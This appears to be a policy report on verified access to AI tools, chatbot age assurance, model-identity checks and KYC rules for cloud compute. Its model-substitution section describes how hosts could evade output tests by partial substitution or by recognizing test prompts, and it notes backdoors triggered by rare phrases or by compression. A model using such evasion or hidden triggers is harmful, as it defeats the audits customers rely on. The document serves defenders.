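Another solution is to give customers the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model. A product that only suggests patches gives its user no way to ask for an exploit. Its safety depends much less on who the customer is, so it should be easier to offer widely. But a patch reveals where the flaw was, and a skilled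 attacker can sometimes work backward from it to an exploit. The provider still has to verify that the customer owns the code, or the product could help someone find flaws in another company's software.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes Tiered Language Models, a design that would put the access control inside a model that anyone can download. Everyone would receive the same file, but its restricted abilities would work only with a secret key. This might extend verified access to open models, though without the monitoring. If the key leaked, the developer couldn't change which key unlocks the copies people had already downloaded.

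### Who gets approved

Basic identity checks scale well. Wybitul estimates that existing services can verify a person once for less than $2, and software can do most of the checking. OpenAI reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces use Daybreak. Judging whether a firm does legitimate offensive work takes much longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but currently takes longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps a company investigating an attack but not a tester who needs Red Team Access for a contract that is about to start.

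The evidence requirements favor established firms. A well-known testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with one accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. Two talented testers who founded a company six months ago would not qualify this way, but they could still qualify with a CVE credit in the firm's name. This is a good alternative because it rewards demonstrated skill instead of size, although it is weaker evidence of honesty because criminals can also report flaws.

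Independent researchers can't apply for the top tiers of either program, however experienced they are. This puts bug bounty hunters at a disadvantage, because they may have to demonstrate an exploit to get paid for finding a flaw in a company's product. One reason for the rule is that an organization has more to lose from misuse and can supervise its staff. OpenAI says some individuals have access to Daybreak Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception.

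OpenAI also doesn't approve Daybreak accounts for people in excluded regions or anyone under 18. A researcher in an excluded country may be protecting the same open-source software as a researcher in London, but will be rejected even with a clean record and an excellent CV. A criminal in that country can still look for a stolen or resold account.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has given AI companies a say in which defenders get the most advanced tools. OpenAI seemed to share this concern in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company said it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised objective criteria instead. Yet its current criteria include the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves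 OpenAI a lot of discretion. Anthropic first shared its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, which was even more selective. According to CyberScoop, the project began with roughly 50 partners and later added about 150 organizations in 15 countries.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the most powerful tier, in collaboration with the US government. The tier covers attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that move money between banks. Government agencies may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out, and a mistake could be disastrous. But applicants must describe which systems they are authorized to attack and what they can't do with a lower tier, and a European grid operator might reasonably hesitate to share that with a foreign government. Anthropic doesn't explain how much of an application officials see or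 whether they can veto it.

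## Stated age, predicted age and identity checks in chatbots

Security professionals verify their identities so that an AI model will do more for them. Most chatbot users have never applied for extra access, and a company mainly needs to know whether they are at least 18. In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans to check users' ages, after lawsuits had alleged that ChatGPT and other chatbots played a role in teenagers' suicides, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

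### Three ways to establish an age

A company can ask chatbot users for their birth date, which is a declared identity. It can also predict their age from how they use the chatbot, which relies on observed behavior, or check a document to get a verified identity. A selfie alone is harder to classify because software can estimate age from a face without identifying the person.

| Method | What the company learns | Who can defeat it | Cost to the user |
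|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Whatever the user types | Any child who enters an earlier year | Almost none |
| Prediction from use | Patterns in the account's activity | A minor who uses the chatbot as an adult would | Ongoing profiling, and restrictions if the prediction is wrong |
| Live selfie | An estimated age | A minor who looks older, or who has an adult's help | A face image sent to a contractor |
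| Government ID and selfie | The birth date, and whether the face matches the photo | A minor with a good forgery or an adult's help | A copy of an identity document, which some people don't have |

Heise's *Youth protection* pointed out that before OpenAI introduced age prediction, its protections for teenagers did nothing for minors who lied about their age or used ChatGPT without logging in. Age prediction can identify minors who lie, but it probably can't help those who are logged out, because it relies on an account's history.

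### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its user is typically active, how usage changes over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer experience. OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it has to be, but taken literally, this rule would put many adults with new accounts under teen protections.

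Since August 18, 2026, the safer experience has been a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*) reports that OpenAI automatically enrolls anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, and anyone it predicts is under 18. OpenAI therefore believes users who say they are minors but uses its age prediction to check those who say they are adults. This makes sense because a child has much more reason to claim to be 30 than an adult has to claim to be 15.

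ChatGPT for Teens reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it shows no ads. OpenAI instructs the model not to call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Teenagers and parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. Parents who link their accounts can manage some settings but can't read the conversations.

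Placing a teenager in this version helps only as much as its protections work. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to the parent. Conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder produced no alerts either. Some other protections worked.

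### How users correct a wrong prediction

When a new prediction moves an adult into ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt to verify. The user opens the account settings and follows a link to Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a birth date or an estimated age. If the check fails, the teen protections may stay on, and a user who runs out of attempts has to contact support, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

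In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. But on its current help page, OpenAI guarantees the option to verify their age only to adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version. Others have to check whether the option is available for their account.

Minors wrongly given adult access can also correct the mistake, but they have little incentive to. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that a teenager in this position can select "I'm under 18" and verify. A linked parent can't do this for them, so a teenager who prefers the adult version can keep it by doing nothing.

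OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account after verification. This gives adults more privacy, but if a parent verifies and then lets a child use the account, OpenAI no longer has a prediction that might reveal the change of user.

### Error rates and the choice of threshold

The only reported error rate is for OpenAI's system, which mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal account of internal information about ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic content. The Decoder repeated it in March 2026 in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The Decoder also reported that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would mean 12 million minors treated as adults. Sherwood News reported the same rate and noted that OpenAI had delayed adult mode. OpenAI may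 have improved the system since those reports.

There are complaints about adults being misclassified as minors, but no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck with teen restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page only that prediction "is not perfect". Without a rate for adults, the 12% is weak evidence of the system's quality, because OpenAI could reduce it to zero by treating everyone as a minor.

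Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. The model scores each user from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the user is more likely to be under 18, and the company puts everyone at or above a threshold into teen mode. The example is invented, but the middle row uses the reported 12% miss rate.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults put in teen mode | Adults as a share of teen mode |
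|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 50 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 protects 18,000 more minors and misclassifies 36,000 more adults, or two adults for each additional minor. Lowering it further to 30 protects another 9,000 minors but misclassifies another 90,000 adults, or ten for each additional minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those adults. Requiring ten adults to take a selfie may be acceptable if it protects one child. It would be much harder to justify if all ten lost their accounts, or if many of them couldn't pass the check.

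### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic doesn't offer a teen version of Claude. In December 2025, it said that users must affirm that they are 18 or over when they create a Claude.ai account. If a user later mentions in a conversation that they are under 18, a classifier flags the statement for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. At the time, Anthropic was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

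The existing classifier still relies on a declared age, although users have less reason to lie in conversation than on a sign-up form. An admission of being underage is fairly believable when it leads to the user losing their account. But "I'm 15" could also be a line from a novel or a message pasted in by a parent asking for advice, so the human review is important.

Minors have more reason to evade a ban than to evade a teen mode. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, suggests that minors may have less incentive to get around safer defaults if the defaults don't make the service worse for them. It also notes that services with safer defaults often have a long relationship with each user and can adapt to their behavior, whereas an adults-only service may have to decide whether to admit someone it has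 never seen before.

Age prediction is also riskier for an adults-only service because the fewer minors it has, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If the rule keeps most children away and only 1% of the million users are minors, the threshold of 50 would flag 8,800 minors and 49,500 adults. About 85% of the flags would then be wrong, compared with 34% before. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for its age classifiers, but they would need to be very accurate to justify banning people without a further check.

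In *Help with age verification*, Seamus (2026), an adult, told a forum for blind users that Anthropic had paused their Claude account because it appeared to belong to a child. The face check then failed repeatedly. The forum was discussing the problem by May 9, but Seamus did not report getting through until November 22, with a spoken test and a state ID. The app was accessible, but positioning a face for the camera is difficult for someone who can't see the screen.

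Seamus used an app from Yoti, another age-checking company. That fits a report in SQ Magazine (2026) that Anthropic uses Yoti for age checks and Persona for identity checks, and that it asks existing users about their age only if there are signs they are under 18.

In some US states, a phone's app store can also block a user before Anthropic has observed any behavior. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Apple and Google send Claude's app an age based on the person's store account. Anthropic can't correct a wrong age, so the user has to ask Apple or Google, or perhaps the parent who set up the account.

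### A document as an appeal

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced identity checks through Persona that ask for a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. In June, the company added the checks to its privacy policy, effective July 8, and many users objected. Anthropic explained that the checks would let people whose accounts it had flagged verify themselves instead of being banned outright. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, describing the change as "an update to the appeals process" for a small subset of users.

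In this arrangement, a user's behavior triggers the check, and the user can appeal by proving their identity. Nearly all users avoid showing a document, and someone flagged by mistake no longer has to lose their account. The arrangement suits age particularly well because a passport shows the user's birth date, while the classifier can only estimate their age. The same document can also confirm a correct flag. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic listed under-18 use among the reasons it might ban someone after verification.

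An identity document is much less useful for resolving other suspicions. TechCrunch reports that the appeals are for accounts flagged for potentially fraudulent activity. If an account looked like part of a reseller's network, a passport can show that it belongs to a real person, but not whether that person is reselling access.

The policy is also broader than Shihipar's explanation. It allows Anthropic to ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", but Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* notes that it doesn't specify which. Anthropic's help page also mentions prompts for access to certain capabilities and for "routine platform integrity checks", so users who have done nothing unusual could be prompted too.

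People whom Anthropic has banned can appeal through a form and, in most cases, export their data. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, equal to 0.4% of all bans. The true share of wrongful bans could be higher, since some people give up or never learn that they can appeal. Many of the other bans were presumably of fraudulent accounts whose owners opened new ones instead of appealing.

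### Where the documents go

An appeals process can put people's documents at risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into the systems of a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had been using the photos to review users' appeals of Discord's decisions about their age.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they don't hold the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona collects and keeps them, that Anthropic can view the records when it reviews an appeal, and that neither company may use them for marketing or to train Anthropic's models. But Discord's documents also leaked from a contractor, so having a contractor store the images doesn't remove the risk. A short retention period is a better protection, because deleted images can't be stolen. OpenAI promises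 deletion within seven days. Anthropic sets Persona's retention period, but its spokesperson did not immediately tell TechCrunch how long it was. Persona may also have to hand over stored data to the US government.

Persona has itself become controversial. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, researchers found that Persona had checked users' biometric data against government watchlists, and Discord dropped its plan to work with the company. Discord now requires any partner that estimates age from faces to do so entirely on the user's device, according to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. This keeps the video off contractors' servers, where it could leak.

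Document checks also exclude adults who have no suitable document. Anthropic refuses expired IDs, temporary paper IDs and digital driver's licenses, so someone waiting for a replacement license might have no acceptable ID. OpenAI's process is less strict, because a selfie is enough in some countries and OpenAI lists residency permits and work authorization cards among the IDs Persona may accept. An adult who fails OpenAI's check usually keeps a restricted ChatGPT account, while one who can't pass Anthropic's may lose access to Claude entirely.

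### The privacy cost of guessing

Behavioral prediction means most people don't have to show an identity document. Discord, which also infers age from behavior, expects over 90% of its users to continue using it as before. But the company has to profile everyone, including the adults it classifies correctly. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and fears, and the topics they raise can now count as evidence of their age. An adult who asks about exams and acne late at night may look like a teenager, and so may a teacher or parent who asks for help with a child's homework.

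Chatbot companies already scan conversations for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and show the user a helpline. An age classifier analyzes the same text, so it adds less intrusion than it would on a service that did no scanning. But it produces new personal information that the user never chose to provide.

OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. It also called possible ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy one, 404 Media reported. People can email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction. They can also stop the predictions by verifying their age, if that option is available to them, which requires giving Persona a selfie or an ID.

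### Laws that make companies choose

Companies will soon have less freedom to rely on a stated age. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 US states with laws on chatbots that can act as companions. Nine of these laws take effect in 2027. California's newest such law, SB 1119, was signed on September 10, 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that it requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start in July. It probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it.

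A company with a chatbot app will mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system supplies. The operating system collects the age when someone sets up an account, so the bracket may still come from a stated age. But the bracket is harder for a child to change later, particularly if a parent set up the phone.

On the web, where that signal may be missing, the company must have "reasonably determined" that a user isn't a minor. California's attorney general has proposed rules that would allow companies to do this with facial analysis, government ID or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Self-declaration and age limits in terms of service would not be sufficient, so Anthropic's sign-up question would not be enough by itself if the law covers Claude. Eichen and Leong don't list prediction from behavior among the accepted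 methods, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's system would be enough. Colorado imposes a similar duty, and its draft rules would allow largely the same techniques.

New York's law, signed on October 28, also takes effect on January 1. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to establish age, including one that doesn't need a government ID, and delete the age data afterward. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. Deleting the data addresses the breach risk, though a company may then have to check the same person again. The option without a government ID addresses the exclusion of people without documents.

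According to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), a company can avoid checking ages in New York by removing the restricted features for everyone. The restrictions cover simulated romantic relationships, which some adults want, as well as encouragement of self-harm and "flattery or sycophancy". Few adults would miss the last two, and a company that removed them for everyone would not need users' birth dates, conversation histories or passports to decide whom to protect from them.

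## Approved-model lists and tests of which model is running

Many organizations use an AI model's name to decide whether to trust it, either by keeping a list of approved models or by banning particular ones. When an outside company runs the model, the name is only a declared identity, and the organization needs other evidence to check it.

### Where organizations enforce their lists

A procurement rule bars staff from buying products that contain a banned model. It can prevent a problem before anyone uses the product, but only if the buyer knows which model the product contains. A device policy controls what employees open or install on work phones and computers. Freifeld's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* quotes an email that told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek".

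An organization whose own software uses AI can also send every request through a gateway, which forwards it only if the model name in the request is on the approved list. This is cheap, and the list is easy to update, but the gateway can't verify which model the host actually runs under that name.

Most of these rules are meant to keep confidential prompts away from an untrusted company or government, or to keep out models with hidden defects. A hospital might also approve one version of a model simply because it tested that version.

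### The US ban on DeepSeek

On October 20, 2026, the US government published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and to remove any they already had. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security warned that prompts sent to DeepSeek's applications could end up in China, where the government has broad access to companies' systems. It also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order doesn't apply to national security systems. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

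Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception. Bot Mutiny dates the order to July 24, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates it to June 26. Whichever date is right, the 60 days would have run out before the public notice appeared.

DeepSeek publishes the *weights* of its models, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. An agency can therefore run a model itself, without contacting DeepSeek. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* and a South Australian Government ruling exempt open models from the two states' own bans if the whole codebase is available for inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has suitable safeguards.

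| Way of using the model | Do prompts reach DeepSeek? | US order | Victoria and South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | Yes | Banned | Banned, with narrow exemptions |
| Downloaded weights on the agency's computers | No | Apparently banned | Allowed under the three conditions |
| The same weights on an American cloud service | No, but the host receives them | Apparently banned | Unclear |
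| A renamed product built on the weights | Depends on the vendor | Banned, if anyone notices | Unclear |

The last two rows are unclear in Australia because both states ban whatever DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which may or may not include another company's copy. Western Australia's narrower ban, set out in *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025), covers DeepSeek's products, applications and web services but not other AI products.

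The local exemption makes sense if the main concern is prompts reaching China. Running a model locally does much less to protect against hidden defects, since these would come with the weights. Inspecting the code would probably not reveal them, because a model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

The US order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so it addresses both concerns, but it is much harder to enforce. In February 2025, for example, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A gateway that searched for "deepseek" would let R1 1776 through. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge.

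Orders of this kind also restrict what contractors can buy (Mayer Brown, 2026). A proposed procurement rule would require contractors to check only the information they already have, and would not require an internal or outside audit (LexBlog, 2026). PilieroMazza, a law firm, describes much the same duty under an earlier order against the software company Acronis. A contractor whose supplier never disclosed its base model could therefore make an honest inquiry and still deliver DeepSeek to an agency.

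### Why a hosted model's name is only a claim

Cai and colleagues' *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines *model substitution* as a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertised and billed for. The motive is usually to cut costs. A provider could replace a model with 405 billion weights with one that has 70 billion, and many customers would not notice on easy questions.

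The host can also compress the right model. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the answers. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the host needs far less hardware. Whether quantizing the model counts as substitution depends on what the host promised.

Hosts update models too, often without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites Grok on X, where rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) in three incidents in 2025. Checking the model's name against an approved list would not have revealed these changes, because the name stayed the same.

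The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of three that claimed to offer models like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The resellers' models often behaved differently from those on the official services, and some had fingerprints consistent with a different model from the one claimed.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which model is running. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies the ways models misidentify themselves, such as claiming to be another model or naming the wrong developer. In the tests for *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to elicit such mistakes, models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, probably in part because training data contains so many conversations with those companies' chatbots. A dishonest host can also put a false name in the system prompt for the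 model to give.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer can instead compare the host's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. A single answer proves little, because a language model's output is partly random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) therefore uses a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether two sets of samples came from the same source.

Suppose an auditor asks the trusted copy and the host's model to flip an imaginary coin 100 times each, with every flip in a new conversation. The trusted copy answers "heads" 70 times and the host's model 50 times. To see whether chance could explain the gap of 20 percentage points, the auditor mixes all 200 answers, deals them at random into two piles of 100 and measures the gap between the piles. Over thousands of shuffles, the gap is 20 points or more only about 0.6% of the time. If the auditor decided beforehand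 to flag any host whose result was below 5%, this host fails. That threshold sets the false positive rate, so an honest host would also fail about one time in 20.

Real answers are longer than one word, so the auditor needs a way to measure the distance between two sets of texts. Gao and colleagues compare answers character by character or token by token and count the positions at which they match. The distance between the two sets, called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is:

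MMD² = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the host's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

In the coin example, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average similarity is 0.58 within the reference set, 0.50 within the host's set and 0.50 between the two sets, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. MMD² would be zero if both sets had the same proportion of heads.

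With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models. Gao and colleagues also applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a host offers a model) that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a false positive rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two of these. Compression or a software difference could also change the answers, so the result doesn't show that the hosts of all 11 endpoints were cheating.

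### How a host can hide a substitution

Cai and colleagues examined cases where the host tries to avoid detection by running a compressed version of the model, substituting another model for only some requests, or using the real model whenever a request looks like a test. Tests that relied only on the text of answers had trouble detecting these tactics. Token probabilities, which a model calculates for each possible next word, gave stronger evidence, but a host can decline to provide them.

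Partial substitution is harder to detect than full substitution because it produces a smaller difference from the reference. Suppose the host in the coin example sends only one request in five to the substitute model. Its share of heads would then be about 66%, four points below the reference. With 100 answers from each side, roughly two-thirds of the shuffles would produce a gap at least that large by chance. The auditor would need about 25 times as many answers to detect this as reliably as full substitution.

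*DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive test by Zhu and colleagues, which takes a single answer from the host and typically 100 from a local reference model, then checks where the host's choice of words ranks among the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes another, which looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next words, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which word is more likely. Continuous monitoring of a host is cheaper with this test than with Gao and colleagues' test, which needs many queries.

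### What a field study of resellers found

*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) is especially useful because it tested commercial resellers twice, covering 36 combinations of a reseller and a model the first time and 35 of them again 11 to 18 days later. The researchers also mixed official answers with answers from substitute models in known proportions to learn how much substitution their tests could detect.

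Six services were flagged in both rounds. This is stronger evidence than a single flag, although a harmless difference in a reseller's setup could have lasted for two weeks and caused both flags.

Seven of the 35 combinations gained or lost a flag between rounds. The reseller may have switched models, or the result may have been close to the threshold both times. Either way, one test is a poor basis for permanently adding a reseller to an allowlist.

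The study also checked whether resellers billed correctly and respected limits on the tools a model could use. A reseller can supply the right model and still overcharge or ignore those limits, and a test of the model's identity would miss both problems.

### Weight hashes and hardware attestation

An organization that downloads a model can verify it much more directly. A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. If the hash of the downloaded weights matches the one the developer published, the organization has the developer's exact file. It can reject any file whose hash doesn't match, without querying the model.

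But the match doesn't show that the developer's file is safe, and an honestly compressed copy will fail the check because it is a different file. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty compressed models, mentions a partial solution by Liu and Tsai, who tested whether they could recreate compressed files bit for bit from the publisher's full-precision versions. It also cites research showing that an attacker can design a model so that compression triggers malicious behavior. An organization that has approved the original model should therefore test the compressed version separately.

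Another limitation of a hash is that a host running the model for a customer can send the correct hash while running a different file. *Hardware attestation* is meant to address this problem by using a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. When the host loads its software there, the chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and sends prompts encrypted so that only the protected area can read them. If the approved software also checks the hash of the weights before loading them, the customer has good evidence of which model will answer.

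The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the software. If the model is secret, the customer may be able to confirm only that the host is using the same file as before. Attestation also has to cover any intermediary that could change an answer before it reaches the customer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router between a customer and a model provider can read every prompt and return a substitute answer without the customer knowing, and proposes running the router in attested hardware.

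Spot checks may require less computation. In the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the host records intermediate results and their hashes as the model works, and the customer recalculates a selected part in protected hardware. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also relies on checking randomly chosen requests. If a host cheats on 10% of requests and an auditor perfectly checks 30 at random, the probability of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Unlike output tests, spot checks don't get much harder when the two models give similar answers. But they need the host's cooperation, which a host has little reason to give if it intends to cheat.

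### False alarms and recognizable tests

An output test can also flag a host that has done nothing wrong. Different chips may round numbers differently, and when two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. For the same reason, tests that look for such near-ties may also flag a harmless software update.

Some tests tolerate ordinary changes better than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that did not flag small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. The method detected compression from 16 to 4 bits with every type of prompt on a model with 4 billion weights, but only with some types on smaller models. Such results help customers choose a test, but they still have to decide which changes matter. *IMMACULATE* treats 8-bit compression as an attack when the normal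 version uses 16 bits, but a customer who wants cheap summaries might welcome it.

Published false positive rates may also leave out flags that customers might consider unfair. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from ten families, defines a false positive as flagging a host that runs the right model in the reference configuration. Flagging a reseller that runs the right model with its own system prompt would therefore not count as a false positive.

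Hosts can also learn to recognize tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same set of prompts for every host, which makes results comparable over time. But a host that learns the prompts can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can make this harder by changing the prompts and mixing them with ordinary work. They also need to avoid repeating a question too many times from one account, because that could look like distillation.

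A model can match the reference model perfectly and still be unsafe. The reference model might give dangerous advice, or contain a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a rare phrase. The host's copy would then have the same defect, and its answers would match.

### When to judge conduct or capability instead

Johnson notes that several of the privacy concerns in the US order banning DeepSeek could apply to other Chinese and American models, yet DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names. A rule about where prompts may go, how long a host may keep them and who may read them would cover all of these models. An agency could partly check compliance by monitoring the traffic that leaves its network, which the order already encourages agencies to do until they have removed DeepSeek.

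Measured capability is also a better basis for approval when the concern is quality. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient notes could require every version to pass the same test on realistic notes. It could then accept a compressed model that passes and reject an official update that doesn't. The hospital would have to repeat the test after each change, including changes to the system prompt, so it would still need a way to know when something had changed.

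The best argument for keeping a list of names is that tests can miss hidden defects. An organization can't test every phrase that might trigger malicious behavior, so if it has good reason to distrust a developer, excluding that developer's weights is safer than relying on a clean test result. Procurement contracts should require vendors to disclose the base model and report any change, so that the ban also covers renamed products. A vendor could still lie, but a buyer who discovered the lie would have grounds to cancel the contract.

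## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Several proposals would make cloud computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google check who their customers are, as banks do under *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and most developers rent them from these companies. The checks could therefore cover developers who train their own models, whom a ban on a named model would not affect.

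### How banks combine identity checks with monitoring

Helton, comparing AI companies with banks, noted that a bank first identifies a customer and then watches for activity that doesn't fit. Weekly cash deposits of $8,000 are normal for a restaurant but odd for a software consultant. US law requires banks to take both steps and to report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. Egan and Heim (2023) use this system as their model in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

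Criminals evade both parts of the know-your-customer rules. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people began splitting large sums into smaller ones. This is called *structuring* and is now itself a crime. Someone with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. None of these deposits triggers a report, but a bank that monitors the account can notice three deposits just below the limit. If the money goes to three different banks, each sees one ordinary deposit.

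Shell companies, which have no real business of their own, can defeat the identity check. A bank looks for a company's *beneficial owners*, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. If five partners each own 20%, none of them meets the ownership test. An owner can also pay someone to pose as the person in charge, and the bank then verifies that person's genuine passport instead of the owner's. Egan and Heim report that shell companies have made enforcement difficult for FinCEN.

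Financial crime compliance cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, according to Egan and Heim, who take the figure from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a seller of compliance services. They don't report what share of banks' alerts prove unfounded, so their paper can't show how much of that money is spent checking innocent customers. The paper does show that rules achieve little without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting and evasion by customers both rose sharply afterward.

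### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim propose know-your-customer checks for customers whose computing use passes a threshold number of total calculations. They suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a few models had reached in 2023. A provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate the total without looking at a customer's data.

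A customer above the threshold would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of its project. The provider would check these against government registries and sanctions lists. It would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

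The provider would set alerts for when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached 100% without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little computing power or an enormous amount. The threshold would still need regular revision. Developers keep using more computing power, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year, while better training methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power.

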